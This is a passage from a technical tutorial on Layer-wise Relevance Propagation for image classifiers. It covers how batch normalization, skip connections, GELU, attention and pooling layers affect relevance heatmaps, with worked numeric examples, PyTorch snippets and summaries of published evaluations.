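This order is typical of VGG networks with batch normalization, ResNets and EfficientNets, according to Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*. In PyTorch, folding a normalization layer `bn` into a convolution `conv` looks like this:

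    model.eval()
    with torch.no_grad():
        scale = bn.weight / torch.sqrt(bn.running_var + bn.eps)
        b = conv.bias if conv.bias is not None else 0
        new_bias = bn.bias + scale * (b - bn.running_mean)
        conv.weight.mul_(scale[:, None, None, None])
        conv.bias = nn.Parameter(new_bias)

An identity layer then replaces `bn`. The logits for a few images should match those of the original network to within rounding error. If they don't, the code has probably paired a normalization layer with the wrong convolution.

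The earlier neuron has activations (1, 2, 1), weights (2, 1, −1) and no bias, so its sum is 3. Suppose batch normalization follows with γ = 1, μ = 1, σ = 2 and β = 1.5. Merging the two layers changes the weights to (1, 0.5, −0.5) and introduces a positive bias of 1.5 + (0 − 1)/2 = 1. The contributions are now 1, 1 and −0.5, which together with the bias give an output of 2.5, the same as (3 − 1)/2 + 1.5.

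Anyone who wants non-positive biases therefore has to constrain b′ instead of b, by keeping β at or below γ(μ − b)/σ. Since μ and σ change during training, it is worth checking this condition again on the finished network.

Rao and colleagues suspect that batch normalization moves much of the evidence into the biases. They argue that centring a layer's inputs around zero makes their signs nearly random, so the sign of a contribution no longer shows whether it supports the class. To test this, they smoothed gradient × input heatmaps, which greatly improved localization on an ordinary VGG19 but did not systematically improve it on a VGG19 with batch normalization. LRP-0 should have the same weakness, because it equals gradient × input when it includes the biases.

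### Folding versus skipping

A simpler treatment skips the normalization layer during the backward pass and sends its relevance unchanged to the layer below. For the neuron above, LRP-z+ then divides the relevance of 2.5 in proportion to the original contributions 2 and 2, giving (1.25, 1.25, 0). LRP-z+ without the bias gives the same result on the folded layer, because multiplying all of a neuron's weights by the same positive number doesn't change their proportions.

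The two treatments differ when the rule counts the bias or the scale is negative. When the bias counts, LRP-z+ on the folded layer assigns 0.83 to each of the first two inputs and to the bias. With a negative scale of γ = −1 and β = 2, the folded weights are (−1, −0.5, 0.5), the bias is 2.5, and the neuron outputs 1. Only the third input now raises the output, so LRP-z+ without the bias gives it all the relevance. Skipping the normalization layer would instead give 0.5 to each of the first two inputs, even though they lowered the output. It is therefore worth checking a network for negative scales before skipping its normalization layers.

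### When batch normalization comes first

Some networks normalize the input of a layer instead of its output. The scales then belong to the input channels, and the offsets pass through the weights before they reach the bias:

    w′_j = w_j γ_j / σ_j
    b′   = b + Σ_j w_j (β_j − γ_j μ_j / σ_j)

Convolutions with zero padding complicate this because the network adds the padding after normalization, so the border has no offset. Pahde and colleagues give the example of a 3 by 3 input, an offset of 1, and a 2 by 2 filter whose weights are all 1. The filter covers one real pixel at a corner of the output, two at an edge and four in the middle, so the bias has to be 1, 2 or 4 depending on the position.

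An ordinary convolution has only one bias per channel, so the software has to store this bias map separately. It can compute the map by passing an image containing only the offsets through the original convolution.

DenseNets add another complication. Each of their layers normalizes the combined outputs of many earlier layers, applies a ReLU and then a convolution. The normalization can't move backward, because those earlier layers also feed other parts of the network, and the ReLU separates it from the convolution ahead. Pahde and colleagues solve this by swapping the normalization and the ReLU. They first compute the input value at which the normalization returns zero:

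    z = μ − β σ / γ

When the scale is positive, normalization followed by a ReLU gives the same result as a threshold function max(x, z) followed by normalization. When the scale is negative, the threshold function is min(x, z). This reordering puts the normalization directly before the convolution, so the two can be folded together.

The paper's formula for negative scales lets x through when x < −z, but the condition should be x < z. For example, if γ = −1, σ = 1, μ = 0 and β = 1, then z = 1. An input of 0 normalizes to 1 and passes the ReLU, but the printed condition would block it.

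The swap can also make LRP-z+ assign relevance to an input that the ReLU had originally switched off. Suppose γ = σ = 1, μ = 2 and β = 0, so z = 2. An input of 1 normalizes to −1, and the ReLU sets it to zero, so the original convolution would give it no relevance. After the swap, the threshold function outputs 2 for the same input. With a weight of 1, the convolution receives a contribution of 2, which a bias of −2 cancels. LRP-z+ ignores the negative bias, so the input may receive relevance.

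### Does canonization improve the heatmaps?

Pahde and colleagues credit the idea of folding batch normalization for LRP to Hui and Binder's *Batchnorm decomposition for deep neural network interpretation* (2019) and Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues' *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Guillemot and colleagues compared folding batch normalization layers with skipping them on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using LRP-z+ in the hidden layers and including biases in the denominators.

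Their CIFAR-10 network had seven convolutional layers with batch normalization and reached 93.8 percent accuracy. Folding gave a clearer contrast between object and background, especially when the background was uneven or close to the object's colour. On MNIST, the convolutional network's heatmaps changed little, apart from slightly less relevance inside the loops of digits such as 0 and 9. Counting the biases may explain part of the effect, since biases absorb relevance from background neurons that fire mainly because of them.

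Folding did not help the dense networks. Two dense MNIST networks with batch normalization reached over 97 percent accuracy, but their heatmaps highlighted the whole centre of the image with or without folding. A similar network without batch normalization gave usable heatmaps. Guillemot and colleagues judged the heatmaps by eye and expected a good one to highlight what a person would, so the study can't show which heatmaps were more faithful to the network.

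Pahde and colleagues ran a much larger test with numerical measures. They computed heatmaps with and without canonization for four pre-trained ImageNet networks, using up to 640 images from each of 50 randomly chosen classes. The table shows their results for LRP-ε in the dense layers and LRP-z+ in the convolutions, with the value before canonization first.

| Network | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Relevance inside the bounding box (higher is better) | Change under small disturbances (lower is better) | Similarity to another class's heatmap (lower is better) |
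|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.19 → 0.21 | 0.57 → 0.54 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.70 → 0.70 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.12 → 0.21 | 0.61 → 0.65 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.48 |

Faithfulness here is the average drop in the class score as blurred patches replace the most relevant regions. DenseNet-121 improved most on this measure, despite the side effect of the swap. Without canonization, many of its heatmaps concentrated on small groups of pixels that did not determine the score. ResNet-18's faithfulness did not change, although more of its relevance fell inside the box.

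The effect of canonization also depended on the choice of rule. With LRP-αβ (α = 2, β = 1) in the convolutions, canonization lowered the faithfulness of heatmaps for EfficientNet-B0 from 0.29 to 0.20. The same combination got worse on Pascal VOC, where objects are less often in the centre of the image. Pahde and colleagues conclude that this rule suits EfficientNets poorly.

Canonization by folding batch normalization did not make the heatmaps more class-specific overall. In DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, heatmaps for different classes became more similar, which Pahde and colleagues explain by a stronger focus on the object that makes the heatmaps overlap. Canonization also didn't restore the class information lost under LRP-z+. In their tests of Excitation Backprop, which is equivalent to LRP-z+, the heatmaps for two classes had a similarity of 1.00 on VGG-16 and 0.97 on ResNet-18, both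 before and after canonization.

A further test used a Relation Network, which answers questions about pictures of simple objects. One of its normalization layers feeds a dense layer with 180 inputs. Canonization must change only the weights for the 48 inputs that come from the image features, because the rest encode positions and the question. With LRP, canonization raised the share of the most relevant pixels that lay on the right objects from 54 to 63 percent for complex questions, but left it at 70 percent for simple ones.

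### Same function, different heatmaps

Canonization also partly answers a broader objection to LRP, that it generally violates implementation invariance. Under this principle, two networks with identical outputs for every input should receive identical explanations. The gradient satisfies it because it depends only on the function the network computes, whereas LRP works through the individual layers, so its result can also depend on how they implement that function.

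Folding batch normalization into the preceding layer can change which inputs receive relevance under LRP-z+. Suppose a neuron's inputs contribute 1 and −2, so their sum is −1, and normalization halves the sum and adds 1, giving 0.5. If LRP-z+ treats normalization as a separate layer, that layer's only input makes a negative contribution, so neither the neuron nor its inputs receive relevance. After folding, the contributions are 0.5 and −1, and the first input receives relevance. Rao and colleagues mention both treatments and used folding in their experiments.

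A programmer's decision to store one affine operation as two layers shouldn't affect an explanation, and canonization removes this source of variation. It doesn't make LRP implementation-invariant in general. Rao and colleagues warn that someone could rewrite a network so that pixels with no influence on the logit receive high relevance. A minimal case has two inputs and the output

    f = x₁ + h₁ − h₂,   where h₁ = max(0, x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂)

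The two hidden neurons always cancel, so x₂ has no influence on f. But at the point (1, 1), the positive contributions are 1 from x₁ and 1 from h₁, so LRP-z+ assigns half the relevance to x₂. LRP-0 assigns it none. This network has no batch normalization, so folding would not change either result.

One defence of LRP is that two networks that reach the same output through different intermediate features should have different explanations. This is reasonable if the user wants to understand one network's internal computation. It is weaker if the heatmap is supposed to show which pixels affected the score, and pixel-flipping is still necessary in that case. LRP-0 gives the same explanation for ReLU networks that compute the same function if it counts the biases, but its heatmaps are noisy like the gradient.

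### Normalization that depends on the image

Folding works because batch normalization uses stored constants after training. Older networks often used local renormalization, which divides each activation by a quantity computed from its neighbours:

    y_k = x_k / (1 + b Σ_i x_i²)^c

Here b and c are constants, and the sum includes neuron k itself. Since the divisor changes with the image, no fixed weights can replace it. The simplest approach is to ignore the divisor and send all relevance to x_k.

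Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, instead used a first-order Taylor expansion that also includes the neighbours:

    contribution of x_k:   x_k / (1 + b x_k²)^c
    contribution of x_j:   −2bc · x_k x_j² / (1 + b Σ_i x_i²)^(c+1)

With b = c = 1, one neighbour and both activations equal to 1, x_k contributes 0.5 and the neighbour contributes −0.22. For each unit of relevance, x_k receives 1.8 and the neighbour, which suppresses it, receives −0.8.

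The benefit depended on the rule used in the other layers. On 5,000 ImageNet images, the Taylor treatment reduced the area under the pixel-flipping curve by 35.8 with LRP-ε at ε = 1 and by 26.8 at ε = 0.01. It slightly increased the area with LRP-αβ at α = 2 (by 0.3) and with LRP-z+ (by 2.0). On MIT Places, a dataset of scenes, the results with LRP-ε were similar, and the area again changed little with LRP-αβ and LRP-z+.

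Layer normalization, common in transformers and newer convolutional networks, raises the same issue. It computes a mean and standard deviation from the channels of the current image. Gibaru and Nyiri treat the standard deviation from the forward pass as a constant, which makes the normalization a linear layer for that image. With C channels, each output has a weight proportional to 1 − 1/C on its own channel and −1/C on every other. This accounts for the subtraction of the mean but, like the simplest treatment of local renormalization, ignores how the inputs affect the standard deviation.

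### Dividing relevance at a skip connection

A residual block in a ResNet outputs x + F(x), where x comes through the skip connection and F(x) from the layers it bypasses. A gradient passes unchanged into both branches of an addition. Software that treated relevance the same way would double the total at every block, and ResNet-50 has 16 blocks. Pahde and colleagues note that the package zennit needs an extra step to apply LRP to these additions. Comparing the total relevance before and after one block shows whether the software handles the addition correctly.

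The simplest rule treats the addition as a neuron with two inputs and weights of 1. If the skip connection carries 2 and the other branch carries −1.9, the sum is 0.1. Suppose the relevance of the sum is also 0.1.

| Rule at the addition | Skip connection | Other branch |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2 | −1.9 |
| LRP-z+ | 0.1 | 0 |
| Proportional to absolute values | 0.051 | 0.049 |

LRP-0 and LRP-z+ have the same weaknesses here as at any other neuron. The last rule, from *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025), conserves relevance and never amplifies it, but it gives positive relevance to a branch that lowered the output. Lee and Millan Arias also cite Otsuki and others (2024) for propagation rules designed for residual connections.

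The result also depends on whether the software treats the addition as a separate step. Suppose the last convolution in the branch has contributions of 3 and −4, and the skip connection adds 2, for an output of 1. Two separate LRP-z+ steps send all relevance through the skip connection, because the branch's sum is −1. If the convolution and addition form a single neuron, its positive contributions are 3 and 2, so the branch receives 60 percent. Both versions conserve relevance, and either is possible after folding batch normalization, so a paper should state which one it used.

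### Activations that can be negative

GELU multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than that input. For an input of 1 it returns 0.84, and for −1 it returns −0.16. LRP can still pass relevance through GELU unchanged because the function has one input and one output, but networks with GELU lack several properties of ReLU networks.

First, the sign of a weight no longer determines the sign of the contribution. A negative activation with a negative weight raises the next neuron's sum, but LRP-z+ as written for ReLU networks would ignore this contribution. The software has to keep the positive products a_j w_jk instead of the positive weights. The `propagate` function given earlier can do this with two forward steps, one using the positive activations and positive weights and the other using the negative activations and negative weights.

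LRP-γ needs a similar correction. If a neuron has contributions of 1 and −2, they sum to −1 and GELU outputs a negative value. Increasing the positive contribution with γ = 1 makes the denominator 2 − 2 = 0. A safer version increases whichever contributions have the same sign as the sum.

LRP-0 also no longer equals gradient × input. For GELU, LRP-0 multiplies by the ratio of output to input, whereas the gradient uses the slope. At an input of −1, the ratio is 0.16 and the slope is −0.08, so the two methods disagree on the sign.

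Gibaru and Nyiri tested the rules on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network with skip connections, layer normalization and GELU. LRP-z+ had conserved the output of VGG-16 once they included the biases, but it lost part of the output of ConvNeXt-Tiny, probably because some neurons have no positive contributions. For example, if a skip connection carries −1 and the other branch carries −0.5, LRP-z+ can't pass the relevance of their sum to either input.

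Their version of LRP-αβ avoids this loss because it passes on all of a neuron's relevance even when the contributions all have the same sign. The activity-weighted variant scored highest on faithfulness among the rules they tested on ConvNeXt-Tiny. It did slightly worse than LRP-z+ on VGG-16, so a ranking from a ReLU network may not hold for a newer architecture.

### Rules for attention and for single operations

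Transformers also multiply values that both depend on the image. In attention, a matrix A of weights says how much each position draws on every other, and multiplying it by a matrix V of values gives the output O. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and others introduced in 2024, divides the relevance of each product equally between the two factors. As Lee and Millan Arias restate it, the share of an attention weight is

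    R(A_ji) = Σ_p  A_ji V_ip · R(O_jp) / (2 O_jp + ε)

The 2 in the denominator reserves half of the relevance for V. This equal split is a choice, and other products need different splits. For example, EfficientNets multiply their channels by learned gates, and Pahde and colleagues assigned all of the relevance to the channels.

The attention weights come from a softmax, for which AttnLRP has another rule. With inputs x_i, outputs s_i and arriving relevances R_i, each input receives

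    x_i (R_i − s_i Σ_j R_j)

Propagating relevance through softmax this way doesn't conserve the total on its own. For inputs (2, 0), the softmax outputs are about (0.88, 0.12). If one unit of relevance arrives at the first output, the first input receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second receives nothing. Such gaps are therefore expected in a transformer's layer totals.

AttnLRP's software needs a modified copy of each model it supports, such as BERT, GPT-2 or a vision transformer. DynamicLRP (Lee and Millan Arias, December 2025) avoids this by assigning rules to basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. PyTorch already records these operations to compute gradients, so DynamicLRP can follow that record backward through any model.

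PyTorch doesn't always store the values that LRP needs. For example, the gradient of an addition is 1 for both inputs, so PyTorch doesn't store the inputs, but the absolute-value rule needs them to divide relevance. When values are missing, DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise, and continues backward until it reaches an operation whose output it can recover. It then recomputes the missing values from that output and sends the delayed relevance down the same path.

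With rules for 47 operations, DynamicLRP covered 99.92 percent of 31,465 operations in 15 architectures, including speech and language models. On VGG it scored 1.77 for faithfulness, compared with 1.69 for a specialized implementation, and on a vision transformer the two performed equally well. The coverage figure doesn't measure how good the rules are. Although DynamicLRP works with single operations, its results still depend on the implementation, because programmers can write the same layer as different sequences of operations.

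### Which advice carries over

Most advice for ReLU networks still applies to a network with batch normalization if the normalization follows a linear layer and has been folded into it. GELU and layer normalization require more changes.

| Advice or property | Batch normalization, folded into the preceding layer | GELU and layer normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Compare relevance totals between layers | Applies, and also tests the skip connections | Applies, but some rules for attention lose relevance by design |
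| LRP-0 equals gradient × input | True if LRP-0 counts the biases | False |
| Keep biases at zero or below | Applies to the folded bias b′ | The deep Taylor argument fails because GELU is not piecewise linear |
| LRP-z+ conserves relevance | True if no folded bias is positive | False where a neuron has only negative contributions |
| Use LRP-ε in dense layers and LRP-z+ or LRP-γ in convolutions | Usually a good starting point | Sort contributions, not weights, by sign, and test the result again |

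DenseNets use ReLUs, but the threshold functions that canonization introduces can output negative values, so LRP-z+ and LRP-γ have to sort contributions by sign there too.

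## Sum, average and max pooling

Canonization leaves a network's pooling layers as they are, so LRP needs a separate rule for them. VGG-16 has five such layers, which apply 2 by 2 windows to each channel and together shrink a grid of 224 by 224 positions to 7 by 7. The three common operations on a window with activations a_1 to a_n are:

    sum        a_k = Σ_j a_j
    average    a_k = (1/n) Σ_j a_j
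    max        a_k = max_j a_j

For a window of (3, 2.9, 0.1, 0), they return 6, 1.5 and 3.

On the way back, LRP has to divide the relevance R_k of this number among the n activations. For max-pooling, Bach and colleagues originally used winner-take-all redistribution, which sends all of R_k to the largest activation. Montavon and colleagues instead recommend proportional redistribution:

    R_j = R_k · a_j / Σ_i a_i

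They recommend it for sum-pooling, max-pooling and the operations in between, which raise the activations to some power before adding them. Both rules conserve relevance, so you can't tell from the layer totals which one a software package uses, but you can tell by passing a single window like the one above through the package.

### Sum-pooling as a ReLU neuron

Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so their sum isn't either, and sum-pooling computes

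    a_k = max(0, Σ_j a_j · 1 + 0)

A sum-pooling unit is an ordinary ReLU neuron with every weight equal to 1 and no bias. LRP-z+ therefore applies unchanged and gives each input relevance in proportion to its activation. LRP-0 and LRP-γ give the same shares because there are no negative contributions for them to treat differently. In average pooling every weight is 1/n, which cancels when the shares are computed.

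LRP-αβ is the exception because a pooling neuron has no negative inputs. With α = 2, a naive implementation therefore passes on twice the relevance the neuron received, which would multiply the total by 32 over the five pooling layers of VGG-16. LRP-z+ is safer for these layers, even if the convolutions use LRP-αβ.

The choice between sum and average pooling hardly matters for the heatmap. Sum pooling over n activations returns n times their average, so replacing average pooling with sum pooling and dividing the next layer's weights by n gives an equivalent network, with every contribution a_j w_jk in that layer unchanged. Average pooling is easier to train with because it keeps activations on a similar scale from layer to layer.

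There are two rules for dividing a max-pooling unit's relevance among its inputs, because max-pooling is not a fixed weighted sum and the formulas for ReLU neurons therefore don't determine the division.

### When the largest activation changes

Suppose the second activation in the example rises from 2.9 to 3.1, and the relevance of the pooling output rises with the maximum, from 3 to 3.1.

| Window | Relevance | Winner-take-all | Proportional |
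|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2.9, 0.1, 0 | 3 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.45, 0.05, 0 |
| 3, 3.1, 0.1, 0 | 3.1 | 0, 3.1, 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.55, 0.05, 0 |

The activations changed by 0.2, and the absolute changes in relevance add up to 6.1 under winner-take-all and 0.1 under the proportional rule. Dividing the change in relevance by the change in activations gives the continuity measure from the shifted-image test, which is 30.5 for winner-take-all and 0.5 for the proportional rule. Winner-take-all would still move all the relevance if the second activation rose only from 2.999 to 3.001.

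Gibaru and Nyiri proved in 2026 that, under winner-take-all, LRP-0, LRP-z+ and their conserving version of LRP-αβ may all jump in this way. Write r_i(j) for the fraction of one unit of relevance at neuron j that ends up on input i. When the winner changes from neuron 1 to neuron 2, the relevance of input i jumps by

    Δ_i = R_k · ( r_i(2) − r_i(1) )

The jumps add up to zero over all inputs, so the total relevance doesn't change. No jump occurs if the pooling output carries no relevance, or if the two neurons pass their relevance down to the inputs in exactly the same way.

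Winner-take-all redistribution in max pooling is a separate source of instability that a better rule in the convolutions cannot remove. LRP-z+ normally stays continuous when a ReLU switches on or off. In the earlier ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs, it gave nearly equal relevances of 0.51 and 0.50 at the point (1.01, 1). A single max-pooling neuron computes the same function, but winner-take-all assigns relevances of (1.01, 0) at that point and (0, 1.01) at (1, 1.01), whatever rule the other layers use.

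In a real network the jump is often smaller than in the table, because neighbouring neurons in a channel apply the same filter to overlapping patches. If one neuron divides its relevance among three pixels as (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the other as (0, 0.5, 0.5), moving 3 units from the first to the second changes the pixels by (−1.5, 0, 1.5), which is half the change inside the pooling window. In the VGG-16 noise experiment described earlier, LRP-z+ heatmaps changed by no more than 0.11 percent, but the winner changed in only 2,785 of about 1.5 million pooling windows, or fewer than 0.2 percent. Moving the image by a pixel would probably change the winner in many more windows, so the shifted-image test is still worth running.

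### Max-pooling and high frequencies in the gradient

Winner-take-all also affects how a single heatmap looks. Suppose every window in a region receives a gradient of 1. Max-pooling assigns 1 to one position in each window and 0 to the other three, while average pooling assigns 0.25 to all four. The max-pooling map therefore alternates between peaks and gaps, giving it strong high spatial frequencies, and the average-pooling map is flat.

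Muzellec, Fel and colleagues measured this effect in *Saliency Strikes Back* (2024). They took the two-dimensional Fourier transform of each explanation, then averaged the amplitudes over 1,000 images and over all directions to get one value per frequency. They fitted a straight line to this curve, where a steeper downward slope means a smoother map with less fine detail. Methods that use the gradient had more high-frequency power than methods that only alter the image and record the new prediction.

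A layer-by-layer analysis of the gradient, working backward through a ResNet50V2 and a VGG16, traced its high frequencies to max-pooling. A checkerboard pattern appeared in the gradient after max-pooling, and the slope of its power spectrum jumped at each max-pooling layer. Untrained networks showed similar jumps, so the cause is the architecture, not training. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling reduced the high-frequency power.

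The VGG16 comparison isolates the effect of max-pooling better than the ResNet comparison, in which Muzellec and colleagues replaced strided convolutions as well as max-pooling. In VGG16, the convolutions between the pooling layers tended to smooth the gradient, and average pooling left it with less high-frequency power than the convolutions did. Max-pooling with a stride of 1 added less high-frequency power than max-pooling with a stride of 2, so part of the effect comes from skipping positions.

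Fine detail in the gradient may be information rather than noise. To check, one test used the gradient to predict how the network's output changes when the image changes slightly, then repeated the prediction with the gradient's high frequencies removed. The error stayed close to that of the full gradient and well below the error with a shuffled gradient, random noise or zeros. Most of the gradient's information about the output for nearby images is therefore in its low frequencies.

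### Filtering out the high frequencies

Their remedy, FORGrad, removes all frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient before the explanation method uses it. They chose the cut-off separately for each network and method, to maximize faithfulness on 1,280 ImageNet images, and tested it on 1,280 others. Faithfulness here is an insertion score minus a deletion score. Deletion is pixel-flipping, and insertion starts from a blank image and adds the most relevant pixels first. Their results for ResNet50 were:

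| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Change under noise (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | 0.67 → 0.53 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.42 → 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.72 → 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (mean gradient over noisy copies) | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.22 → 0.21 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 → 0.35 | 0.28 → 0.22 |
| VarGrad (variance of those gradients) | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.003 → 0.004 |
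| SquareGrad (mean of their squares) | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.003 → 0.005 |

The best method that doesn't use gradients, RISE, scored 0.41 but took 626 seconds for 100 images, while filtered SmoothGrad took 48. The gains were smaller and less consistent on ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. Gradient × input stayed at 0.16 on the transformer, which has no max-pooling, and integrated gradients fell from 0.11 to 0.07 on ConvNeXt.

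The gains come mostly from insertion. When Muzellec and colleagues replaced the blank background with random noise as a control, filtering raised the insertion score of gradient × input from 0.23 to 0.33 but made deletion slightly worse, from 0.08 to 0.11. These scores give a faithfulness of 0.22, although the paper prints 0.35. Deletion improved for only one of the seven methods. A smooth heatmap adds pixels in connected patches, which a network may recognise more easily than scattered ones, so some of the gain could come from how the test works rather than from a better explanation.

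### From gradients to relevance

The study measures gradients and gradient-based methods but does not test any LRP rule by name. Its results apply directly to LRP-0, which equals gradient × input in a network of ReLU and max-pooling layers if LRP-0 includes the biases and uses winner-take-all for max pooling. They apply approximately to LRP-ε when ε is small.

For LRP-γ and LRP-z+, the evidence is indirect. Winner-take-all puts all of a window's relevance at one position, so the same pattern enters at every max-pooling layer. The convolutions below may smooth it more than they smooth a gradient, because LRP-z+ shares all have the same sign and overlapping filters average them. In Gibaru and Nyiri's VGG-16 experiments, LRP-z+ with winner-take-all had one of the highest faithfulness scores, so winner-take-all can still produce a useful heatmap. But that score summed relevance over patches of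 16 by 16 pixels, which would hide a pixel-to-pixel pattern. Computing the Fourier slope of LRP heatmaps with both pooling rules would show whether the pattern remains in a given network's heatmaps.

A low-pass filter keeps a map's average, so filtering a finished LRP heatmap preserves its total relevance. Filtering the gradient first and then multiplying by the pixel values generally does not. For gradient × input, Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering the finished heatmap gave a lower faithfulness score (0.22) than filtering the gradient first (0.26).

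### Activations that did not set the maximum

An obvious objection to the proportional rule is that it gives relevance to activations that had no effect on the output. In the window (3, 2.9, 0.1, 0), the rule assigns the second activation a relevance of 1.45, even though max-pooling would still return 3 if that activation were zero.

But winner-take-all doesn't match the effect of removing activations either. It assigns 3 to the first activation, but removing that one lowers the output only from 3 to 2.9. The output falls to 0.1 only if the 2.9 activation is removed too. The Shapley value from game theory handles such cases by adding the activations to an empty window one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one raises the maximum.

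| Window | Winner-take-all | Proportional | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2.9, 0.1, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.45, 0.05, 0 | 1.53, 1.43, 0.03, 0 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

By this standard, the proportional rule is nearly right when two activations are almost equal, which is also when winner-take-all is unstable. The objection is stronger for the second window. There the first activation is clearly the largest, but the proportional rule assigns half of its relevance to the other activations, which makes the heatmap blurrier than necessary. Dividing relevance in proportion to the squared activations would come close to the Shapley values in both windows and still avoid the jump, but it would need a pixel-flipping test before use.

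This objection doesn't apply to sum and average pooling, because all the activations in the window contribute to the output in exactly the proportions that the rule uses.

### Changing the network or only the backward pass

A practitioner who is unhappy with winner-take-all has three options:

| Repair | Network the heatmap explains | Training | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train with sum or average pooling | A new network | Full | Accuracy may differ |
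| Replace max-pooling in a trained network | A modified network | Fine-tuning | It may rely on different evidence from the original |
| Use the proportional rule for max-pooling | The original network | None | Relevance for activations below the maximum |

Montavon and colleagues recommend the first option because sum and average pooling fit deep Taylor decomposition better. This option also removes the jumps described above, since the output no longer depends on a single winning input. How much it reduces accuracy is an open question. Montavon and colleagues give no figure with their recommendation, and Muzellec and colleagues report none for the networks whose pooling they replaced. Some effect is plausible because average pooling weakens a feature that appears at only one position. For (3, 0, 0, 0) and (3, 3, 3, 3), average pooling returns 0.75 and 3, whereas max-pooling returns 3 for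 both. The layers above may learn to compensate, but finding out requires training both versions on the task.

Replacing the pooling in a trained network changes its predictions immediately. With 2 by 2 windows, the average can be as little as a quarter of the maximum, and the sum can be four times as large. Without biases, five pooling layers could therefore shrink or enlarge the activations by a factor of up to 1,024. Average pooling is the better starting point where neighbouring activations are similar, because it then returns almost the same value as max-pooling. The network still needs fine-tuning, and any batch normalization layers need new means and standard deviations before they are folded. This option makes sense only if the modified network will replace the original in use, because the heatmaps explain the modified network's predictions.

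Changing only the backward pass is much easier. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, did this for RectGrad, a method that passes the gradient back only through neurons whose activation times gradient exceeds a threshold. The threshold made their maps rough, and proportional redistribution through the max-pooling layers made them smoother. To test this, they covered the same corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a patch of random pixels that carried no information about the class, and measured how much relevance each method assigned to it. RectGrad with the proportional rule assigned the least relevance to the patch. RectGrad without the rule also did well, so the good result was probably due mostly to the threshold.

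Their code treats the max-pooling layer as average pooling during the backward pass. An LRP version in PyTorch could look like this:

    def pool_relevance(pool, a, R, eps=1e-10):
        a = a.detach().requires_grad_()
        z = F.avg_pool2d(a, pool.kernel_size, pool.stride, pool.padding)
        s = (R / (z + eps)).detach()
        c, = torch.autograd.grad((z * s).sum(), a)
        return (a * c).detach()

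The forward pass still uses max-pooling, so the predictions don't change. The small `eps` handles windows in which every activation is zero. The original code by Kim and colleagues divides the gradient in proportion to the activations, which should not carry over to LRP because LRP divides the relevance instead. If the gradient at the example window is 1, their version gives the activations gradients of about (0.5, 0.48, 0.02, 0). Multiplying these by the activations gives a total of 2.90 instead of 3, so their version does not conserve relevance.

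In a network with max-pooling, LRP-0 no longer equals gradient × input under the proportional rule. That equality is a useful software test, so it makes sense to run the test with winner-take-all before switching to the proportional rule. For an existing network, the proportional rule is the sensible first thing to try, and pixel-flipping and the shifted-image test can check whether it helps.

### Global pooling at the top

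In a network that ends with global average pooling and one linear layer, applying LRP-0 to the two layers combined gives position p in channel j the relevance a_pj w_jc / N for class c, where N is the number of positions, as shown earlier. Applying LRP-0 to the linear layer and then the proportional rule to the pooling gives the same result, because the channel's average activation cancels.

The instability of max-pooling is worst when the pooling is global, because the two candidates for the maximum can be at opposite ends of the image. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and a channel that detects dogs has an activation of 5 at the left one and 4.9 at the right one. The winner-take-all rule assigns all of the channel's relevance to the left dog. A slight change in brightness could move it all to the right dog, and the heatmap could change sharply because the two neurons may have few pixels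 in common. Under global average pooling, the two dogs receive relevance in the ratio 5 to 4.9, which changes only gradually.

Global average pooling can make heatmaps look diffuse. If a channel on a 7 by 7 grid has an activation of 3 at the object's position and 0.1 at each of the other 48, the background activations add up to 4.8, and the object receives only 38 percent of the channel's relevance. The rule assigns relevance correctly here, because the background supplies the other 62 percent of the channel's average. Making the network ignore such weak background activity would require training it differently.

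The proportional rule is unsafe if the last activations can be negative, as they can after GELU. For example, activations of 1 and −0.9 at two positions sum to 0.1, so the rule would split one unit of relevance into shares of 10 and −9. Combining the pooling and the linear layer into one LRP-0 step avoids dividing by such small sums, because each position then receives a_pj w_jc / N.

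## Propagation rules for the input layer

The last step of the backward pass carries relevance from the first convolution to the pixels. The rules for hidden layers work poorly here because they assume that the inputs are ReLU outputs, which are never negative and are zero when a feature is absent, whereas a pixel value of zero represents a colour like any other value.

Suppose a neuron takes input from two pixels on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The pixels are (0.8, 0), the weights are (2, −1), and there is no bias, so the sum is 1.6. If the neuron's relevance is also 1.6, LRP-0 assigns (1.6, 0) to the pixels. The second pixel gets no relevance because its value is zero, but if it were white, the sum would fall to 0.6. Being black helped the neuron fire, yet the heatmap would be blank at that pixel, a symptom mentioned earlier.

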